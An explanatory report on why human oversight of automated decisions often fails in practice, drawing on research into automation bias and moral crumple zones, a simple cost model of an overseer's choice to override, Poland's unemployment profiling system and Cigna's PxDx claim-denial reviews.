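# Organisational, economic and power-related barriers to human oversight of automated decisions

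## What human oversight asks of the organisation around it

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person monitors an automated system, judges its outputs and can intervene before or after they take effect. Governments and companies rely on it where software helps decide who gets a welfare benefit, a job interview, a loan, medical treatment or release from custody. The overseer usually works for the organisation that uses the software. That organisation controls her caseload, targets and career prospects, and so determines much of what she can do about a wrong output.

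In a hypothetical housing benefit claim, the claimant declares her income and software compares the figure with payroll records. The two do not match, because her employer has reported one month's wages twice, so the caseworker's screen shows a score and a recommendation to refuse. To correct the error, the caseworker has to see the payroll entries behind the score and know that duplicate entries happen. She needs perhaps twenty minutes to telephone the claimant's employer, and a way to change the result that her superiors will not reverse by default. She also has to think the call is worth making when forty other claims are waiting and her manager counts how many she closes. The caseworker's employer has to arrange most of this, and better software would supply only part of it.

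### Terms

The caseworker is the overseer, whatever her job title, and the claimant is the affected person. The provider is the organisation that builds a system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work and employs or hires the overseers. The European Union's AI Act also divides duties between provider and deployer. As *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) summarises Articles 14 and 26, the provider has to make oversight possible, and the deployer has to assign it to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

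How an overseer comes to override an output, meaning to reject or change it, depends partly on her place in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person who works as a gate from one who works as a switch. A caseworker is a gate if a refusal letter cannot go out without her signature, and a switch if it goes out overnight unless she stops it. A compulsory signature makes her a gate even when signing has become routine, so the signature shows that she acted but not whether she examined anything. Approving outputs without examining them is called rubber-stamping, and it makes the decision automated in practice. Policies generally do not count rubber-stamping as oversight, but *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) objects that they give no standard for what does count.

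The override rate, the share of outputs that overseers reject or change, does not show on its own whether oversight is working. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, cites an external audit of VioGén in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). VioGén is a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, and police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, an override rate of 5 per cent. That rate could come from attentive officers using an accurate tool or from inattentive officers using a poor one.

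Inattention of this kind is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is most likely where a system usually works well, because a busy person then has good reason to turn her attention elsewhere. If nothing goes wrong for some time, the habit can harden into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Overseers also make the opposite error, overriding correct outputs because they distrust the system or overrate themselves. Deference can also fade over time. *Data Governance for Generative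 and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier practice.

Whether overseers get better or worse at the job depends on feedback. Overseers can learn how their past decisions turned out, they can report errors to managers or to the provider, and affected persons can complain, appeal or report problems anonymously. In the housing case, all three kinds of feedback are easily lost. A claimant who is wrongly refused may appeal, but the caseworker never learns the result if another department hears appeals. A claimant who is wrongly paid has little reason to report it. Reporting errors to managers also depends on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that nobody will suffer for admitting errors or raising doubts.

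The EDPS treats human oversight as one of several complementary safeguards, which also include testing before use, data checks, impact assessments, audits, notice to affected persons and appeals. It warns that organisations may put off thorough testing because they assume human checks will catch any remaining problems. A deployer that does this may still meet the wording of a rule by having a person at every screen. This would be minimum compliance, meaning that the deployer does only what the wording requires, whether or not that serves the rule's purpose.

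### Four conditions and who controls them

Sterz and her co-authors, who come from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that to do this reliably, a person needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation she is deciding on), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. How much of each is enough depends on the setting.

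Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the outcome. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options, including unattractive ones, from "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or intervening in a workplace that disregards interventions by default. An employer can create a pseudo-option without changing the software, for example by requiring a supervisor's countersignature that never comes or by letting a later batch run restore the original score. It can also remove causal power by letting the chance to change an output lapse before anyone could reasonably use it.

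People seem to feel less responsible for a decision when they have only one option. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, put 274 people in charge of a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. The screen listed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them open. Participants with one open action felt significantly less responsible when the drone crashed, but there was no significant difference between those with two, four or six. Everyone could also reject all the actions on offer, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably, the researchers suggest, because rejecting everything could not save the drone. The participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and the questionnaire measured how responsible they felt, not how hard they looked for errors. Those with one open action made the best decisions,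 because the simulated system had already removed the wrong actions. Still, a caseworker who can only accept a score or send the file back to the same queue is in much the same position as they were.

Epistemic access requires only that the caseworker know enough to recognise that something is wrong and what would fix it. Employers influence this by hiring people who know the benefit rules, giving them access to the underlying records, and training them. Of the sixteen helpful and harmful factors that Sterz and colleagues list, training is the only one they link to all four conditions, though they present these links as reasoned examples that still need empirical testing. The EDPS recommends that training include cases in which the system was wrong, because direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias. A person who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the evidence that agrees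 with it, so a deployer may do better to have overseers record their own view before they see the score. This adds minutes to every file, which the organisation has to budget for.

Self-control has roughly its ordinary meaning in the paper: the overseer can choose any of the courses open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. The paper's example is supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person cannot stay focused. The employer controls shift lengths, breaks, staffing and the variety of the work. The EDPS describes far worse conditions among outsourced content moderators, who have seconds to judge images of violence or child abuse that software has flagged, often without mental health support.

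When the EDPS restates the four conditions, it replaces Sterz and her co-authors' self-control with "agency", which brings in fear of consequences, a concern they do not stress under that heading. An alert and well-rested caseworker may still leave a wrong score alone because she fears what will happen to her if she changes it, particularly if the system later proves to have been right. Employers influence that fear through sanctions and through what they leave unsaid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says an overseer has authority when overriding does not harm their career under a throughput metric, that is, a target for the number of cases handled. By that test, a job description that permits overrides is not enough if the employee's appraisal falls each time she makes one.

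The remaining condition is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to the other interests involved. Sometimes this is a matter of character. Sterz and colleagues give the case of a racist who overrides a university admissions system to push down applicants of colour. But their account of role conflict places the problem in the design of the job. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates, and must also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them, has two duties that conflict whenever fairness means inviting someone with a lower score. The EDPS likewise holds that time limits, cost limits and profit targets shape what overseers set out to do. Accountability may make an overseer more careful if she expects to have to explain herself, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may learn to accept its outputs instead.

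These conditions overlap in practice. An employer who cuts the time for each file from twenty minutes to four reduces what the caseworker can find out, tires her faster and, if the day is short enough, removes her chance to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts available time, resources and clear responsibilities among the organisational factors in oversight. It also divides oversight among several people. One corrects individual outputs as they appear, another watches for patterns over weeks and has the system retrained, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. A caseworker cannot see from her own forty files that the payroll feed duplicates entries across a whole region, so someone else has to look for such patterns, and she needs a way to reach them.

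### The moral crumple zone

Sterz and her co-authors conclude from their definition that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for how she oversees the system, and that a person who lacks any of the three is not fully responsible, or not responsible at all. Organisations, courts and newspapers do not always assign blame on that basis. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this mismatch after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failed system absorbs the blame, although she had limited control over the system, and this protects the reputation of the technology.

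Elish's leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then jammed open. The control room gave the operators misleading information about the water, and they switched off the emergency pumps. News reports, based on statements from plant managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator, blamed human error. Without denying that the operators made mistakes, Elish also points to the design of the control room, the managers' decision not to shut down the reactor during weeks of trouble with a pipe, and instructions to test valves in a way that saved the managers time and money.

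The same pattern appeared in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Within days, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver had been looking down, but federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own automatic braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to hospitals, where a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines and people blame the nurse whose job has become to catch such errors.

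A crumple zone does not form after every failure. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and blame went to the manufacturer, not the technicians. Elish attributes this to two things. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and the technicians had no sign of the malfunction except patients' complaints of pain. The person nearest a failure therefore seems most likely to be blamed when it becomes public at once and she appears to have had a chance to stop it. A benefits caseworker fits this pattern only in part, since her name is on every file she handles but errors in those files surface slowly.

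A handful of famous accidents can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, asked some 1,800 people across four experiments to judge a mistake by a two-member bank lending team, with no indication of which member was at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI system than when it was a second person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers attribute this to perceived autonomy, meaning that people saw the AI system as less free to act otherwise. They did not preregister the experiments, and all four used imagined scenarios. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study with mock jurors, cites conflicting earlier work on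 driving. Awad and colleagues found less blame for the automated member of a driving team when both drivers erred, while Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers. None of these studies measures what employers do to their own staff after an error, which is probably what an overseer considers when she decides whether to sign.

### A model of the overseer's choice

A little arithmetic shows how effort, penalties and the chance of discovery work together. The model is an illustration and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the caseworker minds only what a decision costs her personally, and let

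- p be the chance, as she sees it, that the output is wrong;
- c be the effort of overriding, such as the telephone call and the written justification;
- R be the penalty for overriding an output that was correct;
- A be the penalty for accepting an output that was wrong;
- d be the chance that someone traces a wrong acceptance back to her.

If she accepts, her expected cost is p × d × A. If she overrides, she pays c for certain, and she also pays R if the output was correct, which has a chance of 1 − p. Overriding is cheaper for her when pdA is greater than c + (1 − p)R. Gathering the terms in p gives the threshold:

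p > (c + R) / (dA + R)

Let c = 0.5, R = 2 and A = 10. If one in ten wrong acceptances is traced to her (d = 0.1), the threshold is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83, so she lets an output stand even when she thinks it is three times as likely to be wrong as right. If every wrong acceptance is traced to her (d = 1), the threshold falls to 2.5 / 12, or 0.21, even though the penalties are the same.

| Situation | c | R | A | d | She overrides when p exceeds |
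|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors seldom traced | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Errors always traced | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Errors seldom traced, no penalty for a mistaken override | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Errors almost never traced | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 0.04 | never |

In the last row, c is greater than dA, and the formula gives 2.5 / 2.4, which is higher than any probability can be. Even if she is certain that the score is wrong, she accepts it, because correcting it takes an effort of 0.5 and the expected penalty for accepting it is only 0.4. R drops out here because she runs no risk of correcting a right answer. A harsher penalty does not help much if it is almost never imposed. For example, with A raised to 100 and d at 0.004, dA is still 0.4. The blame that falls on someone in a moral crumple zone can be like this, ruinous but too unlikely to affect their everyday work.

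The threshold also determines how much evidence she needs. Suppose one output in twenty is wrong. To raise the probability of an error from 0.05 to 0.83, she must find something in the file that is 95 times as likely to appear in a wrong case as in a right one. To reach 0.21, she needs something only five times as likely. A payroll entry that merely looks odd might meet the lower standard but would hardly ever meet the higher one.

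Employers can directly change every term except p. A duty to report each override raises c, and so does a quota that makes it hard to spare twenty minutes for a telephone call. R rises when managers treat a mistaken override as insubordination. Audits and appeals raise d, provided that the results reach the person who made the decision. But with a threshold as low as 0.21, the caseworker will change many outputs that she believes are probably right in order to protect herself, and some of those changes will do harm.

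The model takes p as given, although finding out whether an output deserves suspicion takes work, and automation bias may lead the caseworker to set p too low. It also leaves out the options of asking a colleague or sending the file to a specialist. Most importantly, it ignores that people in these jobs have professional ethics and may care what happens to the claimant. Suppose the caseworker feels a wrong refusal as a loss of 5 to herself, whether or not anyone finds out. The denominator grows by 5, and with d at 0.1 the threshold drops from 0.83 to 0.31. With d at zero the threshold is 0.36, so she will correct an error that nobody could trace to her, which a purely self-interested caseworker never does.

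## Employment offices in Poland: overrides that managers discouraged

From 2014 to 2019, every public employment office in Poland used the same software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. The adviser who interviewed each person (officially a "client counsellor") had the right to reject the result. Early figures show that advisers did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, although many thought poorly of the software. Most of the evidence about their reasons comes from Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, two sociologists at the University of Warsaw who studied the system over several years.

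### How the profiling worked

Before the reform, Polish law gave priority for training, subsidised jobs and similar help to groups such as young people, single parents and the long-term unemployed. These groups eventually included about 90 per cent of the unemployed, so staff in effect chose who got the few places, and critics accused them of favouring the people who were easiest to find jobs for. The Ministry of Labour and Social Policy presented profiling as the remedy, because a standard questionnaire would apply the same criteria in every office.

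The questionnaire had 24 questions. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), the software filled in eight of the answers from registration data such as age, sex, education, disability, length of unemployment and missed appointments. The adviser asked the other sixteen as open questions and ticked the closest answer on a list. The Ministry recommended keeping the list hidden because it expected people to give false answers if they knew the options.

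The Ministry also kept the scoring secret until a leak and a court case revealed it. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020) describes a simple sum in which each answer earned between 0 and 8 points and a higher total meant lower "employability". The table shows the three groups, which the law called profiles, with shares taken from Jędrzej Niklas's article *Poland* (AlgorithmWatch, 2019).

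| Profile | Points | Share of unemployed people | Help the person could apply for |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 22 | 2 to 5 per cent | Mainly job placement; training or a business subsidy if the office thought it justified |
| II | 23 to 59 | About two thirds | Placement, counselling, training, apprenticeships, business subsidies, subsidised jobs |
| III | 60 to 155 | About 30 per cent | None of the regular programmes; only special programmes and outsourced services, which few offices ran |

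Some of the points had little to do with a person's chances of finding work. Every woman started with one point for her sex. Registration brought free public health insurance, and a man who gave that as his main reason for registering received 4 points. He received 4 more if he said he would not have registered if he had other insurance, and another 7 if he thought the office ought to find him a job, for a total of 15. Someone who said he had come for training, would have registered anyway and expected to find work with some help would have received no points for those answers.

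The two sociologists estimated that profile III left between 300,000 and 400,000 people a year with hardly any access to programmes. Its one advantage for them was that they kept their health insurance without having to look for work, whereas people in the other two profiles could lose it if they did not cooperate.

### The right to change a profile

The Ministry described the software as advisory and left the final decision to staff. An adviser could accept the software's profile without giving a reason, but to refuse it she had to type a justification. She also saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered all changes, and the Ministry could inspect them.

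In a 2015 letter to the directors of employment offices, the Ministry reported that advisers had changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, and that 49.3 per cent of advisers had done so at least once. These are the Ministry's own counts from the software's records, and they cover only the system's early period. For later years, the research gives only an upper limit of 4 per cent for corrections.

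Together, the two percentages suggest that the changes clustered among certain advisers or in certain offices, and that many other advisers never tried to make one. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each adviser. If every adviser had profiled that many, a rate of 0.58 per cent would mean about 1.4 changes each. If all advisers had been equally ready to make changes, roughly three quarters would have made at least one by chance, but only about half did. The estimate is rough, since caseloads varied and some advisers will have done few interviews.

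The British Home Office reportedly built a similar imbalance into IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), a tool that recommends what immigration officers should do next in a case. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officers have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The Home Office has replied that the tool follows fixed rules and that a person remains responsible for each decision. That may well be true, but it does not address the complaint that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it.

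In Poland, advisers had to give a justification only when they disagreed with the system. Asking for one can restrain an overseer who overrides out of prejudice or on a whim, and it can show the provider where the system goes wrong. But if a person wrongly ended up in profile III because her adviser accepted the score, the adviser never had to defend that choice in writing, and the profiling rules gave the person no right of appeal. The Ministry had raised the override threshold by making overrides more burdensome and leaving wrong acceptances almost impossible to trace.

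### Why advisers seldom used it

The simplest explanation is lack of time. The reform gave the offices a new duty without giving them more staff, and at first they had to profile everyone already registered as well as new arrivals. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, published a report on the system in 2015, based on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. One short-staffed office in that research interviewed 60 to 70 people a day, for about seven minutes each. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Spending two minutes writing a justification would have made a four-minute interview 50 per cent longer. Many interviews also took place in shared or open-plan offices, where an unemployed person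 might not want to mention an illness or a prison sentence that would have given the adviser grounds to change the profile.

Advisers also had little help in deciding when a change was right. The EDPS account of the Polish case lists insufficient training and a lack of clear guidelines on when and how to override. The ministerial handbook's ground for a change was a mismatch between the unemployed person's attitude and her answers. An adviser who followed this would have been looking for dishonest claimants, when the fault might equally lie in the questionnaire. Niklas points out in his article for AlgorithmWatch that the Ministry wanted staff to keep the final say but also wanted decisions to become more uniform. An adviser who often overrode the system could not know whether her superiors would see this as good judgement or as a failure to apply the system.

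Niklas reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but that they also worried about repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The Ministry examined the reasons for changing profiles in a 2014 report, which *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses as a source. Such a report can be a sensible way to learn from staff, but it may look more like supervision to an adviser who has just read a warning that the system registers her changes.

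According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS does not say how many did so, and the evidence here is thinner than the figures on caseload, but the structure of the service makes the claim plausible. Local governments had run the employment offices since 2000, so the Ministry could not simply give managers orders. However, it controlled the software, which gave it a list of every case in which an office had departed from the recommended profile. A manager who wanted to avoid questions could keep that list short by discouraging overrides. For an adviser under such a manager, the button that changed a profile was close to what Sterz and her co-authors call a pseudo-option, because the button worked but she was not free to press it.

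Managers may also have discouraged overrides for financial reasons. The same reform rewarded offices whose programmes led to jobs, and the offices could pass the reward on to staff as bonuses. One senior manager told the two sociologists that he urged his staff to "pick raisins", meaning spend the budget on people who were almost certain to succeed. He did not need overrides for this, because the law already let an office give profile II services to someone in profile I in exceptional cases. An adviser who moved someone up from profile III, however, would have made a person with poor prospects eligible for a programme whose results counted towards the bonus. This gave managers an incentive to discourage such overrides, although the researchers do not report that managers blocked any for this reason.

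It is unclear how much each of these causes contributed. The 2022 study, which drew on interviews, documents and statistics, attributes the reluctance to policy and organisational factors, alongside advisers' ways of working around the software. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) later sorted the influences into four types: policy, organisational, professional and technological. She argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines. Excessive trust does not convincingly explain the behaviour of the Polish advisers as a group, since the 2022 study found that they were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it.

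Niklas found that in many areas the computer made the final decision, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. He links this difference to local organisational culture. Every office had the same software, with the same warning and the same box for a justification, so these features cannot explain why practice varied. Local management could explain it, but so could staffing, which also varied between offices. Separating the two would require comparing override rates in offices with similar caseloads.

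### Changing the answers instead

An adviser who disagreed with the software could also influence the answers before the software added them up, and the system would record no override.

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the best-known account of this kind of discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers face more demand than they can meet and rules that do not fit every case. They cope by developing routines and shortcuts, which become the policy that the public experiences. In Lipsky's account, officials exercise discretion within a framework of law. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue that Polish advisers had no such framework, because the criteria for each profile were in the algorithm and not in the statute. The advisers exercised their discretion over the questionnaire instead.

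The questions left advisers plenty of room to steer the answers. One asked what the person was able or ready to do to improve her chances of employment, and the hidden list of answers included moving house, working shifts, going abroad and taking a job without a contract. Hardly anyone would think of all these unprompted. An adviser could read the question out and wait, or explain it and suggest possibilities. "Here we need to steer", one experienced adviser said. Many people also gave conditional answers, for example that they would commute for three hours a day if the pay was high enough, and the adviser had to decide on the spot whether that counted as readiness.

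An adviser could change a person's profile by ticking a different answer. Suppose that a woman's answers add up to 61 points, two more than profile II allows. She says she registered both for the health insurance and to get training, but the form accepts only one main reason. If the adviser ticks insurance, she stays in profile III, with almost no help on offer. If the adviser ticks training, her total falls to 57 and she can apply for the full range of programmes. Either answer would be true, but ticking training has the same effect as an override, without a warning, a justification or an entry in the Ministry's list.

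Some advisers did adjust results to suit the individual, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a report on automated systems in Polish welfare. But this discretion could also harm people. Advisers sometimes skipped a question because they thought they knew the answer, and might infer from a few job offers refused years earlier that someone did not want to work. Unemployed people could not correct these answers because they never saw what the adviser had ticked. One man the researchers interviewed had not known he was being profiled and could not say which profile he had.

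The question about obstacles to taking up work had 22 possible answers, which did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one adviser ticked "too much competition" when she thought the real obstacle was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills when she thought it was hygiene. Other advisers asked further questions until they found a listed problem, such as poor health, that they could connect with the homelessness. A third approach was to make sure that the person ended up in profile III whatever the score. These were practical ways to deal with a badly designed form, but they also hid the defect. Anyone at the Ministry who looked at the data would have seen jobseekers troubled by competition, with no sign that the list lacked an answer advisers kept needing.

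The Ministry also could not rely on complaints to reveal mistakes, because a wrong profile sometimes suited both the unemployed person and the adviser. Staff believed that many people in profile III had registered only for the insurance. Those who had could keep it without further obligations, and the adviser had one less case to manage. One office saw people in profile III as rarely as twice a year, and people in profile II as often as once a week. An adviser there called it "a big plus" that she did not have to take care of the third group, because it left her time for those she could help. She had more than 200 people on her list, so this was an understandable way to ration her time. But someone the software had wrongly put in profile III might wait six months for the next conversation in which anybody could notice the mistake.

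### What a low override rate can prove

The Polish override rate of 0.58 per cent is as ambiguous on its own as the 5 per cent for VioGén, the Spanish domestic-violence tool. But a low rate limits how many errors overseers can have corrected by overriding. Let r be the override rate and e the share of outputs that are wrong. Even if every override corrected an error, overrides could have corrected at most r / e of the errors. The table applies this limit to both systems.

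| Share of outputs that are wrong | Most that overrides could correct in Poland (r = 0.58%) | Most that overrides could correct in Spain (r = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% of errors | All errors |
| 5% | 12% | All errors |
| 10% | 6% | 50% |
| 20% | 3% | 25% |

If one Polish profile in ten was wrong, overrides left at least 94 per cent of the errors in place. At the same error rate, Spanish officers could have corrected anywhere from none to half of the errors, depending on which cases they changed. To find out how many errors officers correct, someone has to establish the error rate independently, for instance by planting known errors among the files.

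The direction of the changes also matters. An officer who lowers a woman's risk score may be blamed if her partner then attacks her, whereas if he leaves the score alone, he can say that he followed the system. Raising the score is safer for him, though it uses up police protection that another woman may need. Officers may well raise scores more readily than they lower them, but the 5 per cent figure combines the two and so does not show whether they do. The Polish figure likewise does not separate moves into profile III from moves out of it.

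In Poland, nobody had established what a correct profile was. Under the law, help should be appropriate to a person's needs, but the Ministry adjusted the formula during development so that about 60 per cent of people would fall into profile II and 20 per cent into each of the other two. It later changed the target to 70 and 15 per cent. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, conclude that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, and that they had fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. An adviser could therefore know that a profile was bad for a particular person without being able to show that the software had made a mistake. These findings also make it hard to argue that the low override rate showed the system was accurate.

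Advisers had already shaped some of the profiles they accepted by steering the answers, so the override rate understates their influence on the outcome. Steering left no trace, so it is impossible to say by how much. The rate is better evidence about the safeguard that the Ministry had announced. Once the software had calculated a profile, advisers left it unchanged in more than 99 per cent of cases, whatever they thought of it.

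### Audit, court ruling and repeal

Pressure to end the system came mostly from outside the employment offices. Panoptykon requested the questions and scoring rules from the Ministry under freedom of information law. The Ministry refused, saying the algorithm was not public information, but in 2016 an administrative court ruled against the Ministry. After Panoptykon published the rules, unemployed people could see for the first time how their answers were scored, and some used this to get the profile they wanted. Panoptykon's report had also called for a right to appeal against the categorisation. Without one, people who objected had to complain under general administrative law, and Niklas writes that many did.

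The Supreme Audit Office examined profiling as part of a wider review of the employment service and found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The scoring treated women differently from men, and single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to profile III. An adviser could hardly have noticed these patterns from her interviews, because one extra point in a single file does not look like an error.

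Staff opinion eventually reached the government through an official evaluation, in which 44 per cent of local offices said that profiling was useless in their daily work (GISWatch gives this as 44 per cent of staff) and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Yet the override rate was below 1 per cent, which suggests that people may be willing to criticise a system in a survey but unwilling to contradict it in an individual case under their own name.

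The Human Rights Commissioner brought the decisive challenge on formal grounds, arguing before the Constitutional Tribunal that parliament should have specified in the statute which personal data the profiling system could use, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. In 2018 the Tribunal agreed that this breached the constitution. It did not rule that the scoring was unfair or that the advisers' control was inadequate, so the government could have tried to save the system by moving the list of data into the statute. Instead, after several years of criticism, the government chose to abolish profiling, which ended in 2019.

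## American health insurers: denial reviews measured by speed and cost

Cigna is one of the largest American health insurers. Over two months in 2022, its doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company records that the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reviewed with The Capitol Forum. By comparison, Polish employment advisers had about four minutes to interview an unemployed person and judge whether software had put her in the right group. *Denied by AI*, a series by the health news site STAT, reported that staff at naviHealth, which uses computer predictions to manage care after a hospital stay, could lose their jobs if they departed from the length of stay the software predicted.

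American insurers can refuse to pay for care that is not "medically necessary". In many states, a medical director, who is a doctor employed by the insurer, must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. When software recommends the refusal, this doctor is the overseer and the patient is the affected person.

### How a claim passed through PxDx

PxDx stands for "procedure to diagnosis". Each bill a clinic sends to Cigna has one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each procedure necessary. If the two codes match on that list, the software pays the claim. If they do not, it marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit", said one,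 who estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds. At the average speed in Cigna's records, 50 claims would take one minute.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and his physician suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. The medical director who signed the refusal had rejected about 60,000 claims in one month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer then read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The first refusal is consistent with a doctor never having looked at the records, but the second doctor cited them and still followed the logic of the list, so more time would not have corrected every error.

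Cigna built PxDx to reduce the cost of denying claims. Under the usual procedure, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Paying for a cheap test made more sense than denying it. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, told ProPublica that his team created the list so that the company could refuse such claims cheaply. He said the aim was to stop paying for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and that the system had saved billions of dollars. Another former official who helped conceive it recalled worrying about a "legal gray zone", but said Cigna's lawyers approved the idea.

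### What a longer review would cost

The table shows how much working time 300,000 reviews take at different speeds, assuming a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| Time per review | Total time | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 10 seconds | 833 hours | 2.6 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 78 |

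According to ProPublica, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the first director would have needed about 40 hours, or one working week, to review all 121,000. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have occupied more than thirty doctors over the same two months. These figures support Muney's statement that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

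Cigna could probably have afforded a review somewhere between a full one and a batch signature. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its officials estimated that this would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. The traditional review, at a few hundred dollars per claim, would have cost more than it saved. Five minutes of a doctor's time, at an assumed $150 an hour, would have cost $12.50 per claim, or about 9 per cent of the saving. This excludes the cost of obtaining the medical records, without which five minutes might not help much. Cigna added the test to the list, although it acknowledged in a presentation that the denials would create a "negative customer experience".

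Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report any bonus for speed or penalty for slowness, so it is unclear how strongly the scorecard influenced them. But a doctor who opened files would have scored lower on speed, and the scorecard, as ProPublica describes it, gave no credit for finding errors.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna disputes much of this. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software that matches codes and speeds up payment to doctors, with no artificial intelligence or algorithm. The company applies it to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. Cigna argues that the review denies nobody care because it takes place after treatment. Most patients also pay nothing extra, because a clinic in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused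 service.

In a longer statement on its website, Cigna adds that the system automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks and that its denials make up less than 1 per cent of all the company's claims. A doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, or appeal. Cigna compares PxDx to the way Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, handles claims with the wrong diagnosis code. ProPublica counters that Medicare's automatic checks reject wrongly coded claims but do not refuse payment on medical grounds.

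Cigna says that medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match and are available to discuss them with the treating physician. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say they could reject claims without examining them. The trade publication Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, reports the company's position that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim and that no more than 50 are sent at a time. A physician could review a batch of 50 carefully or sign it in a minute, and Cigna's statement does not give a different average review time.

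The 94 per cent figure can be reconciled with ProPublica's numbers. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6 per cent, PxDx would have checked about five million claims in those two months. That would support Cigna's point that the system pays most claims, but it would not show whether the 300,000 denials were correct.

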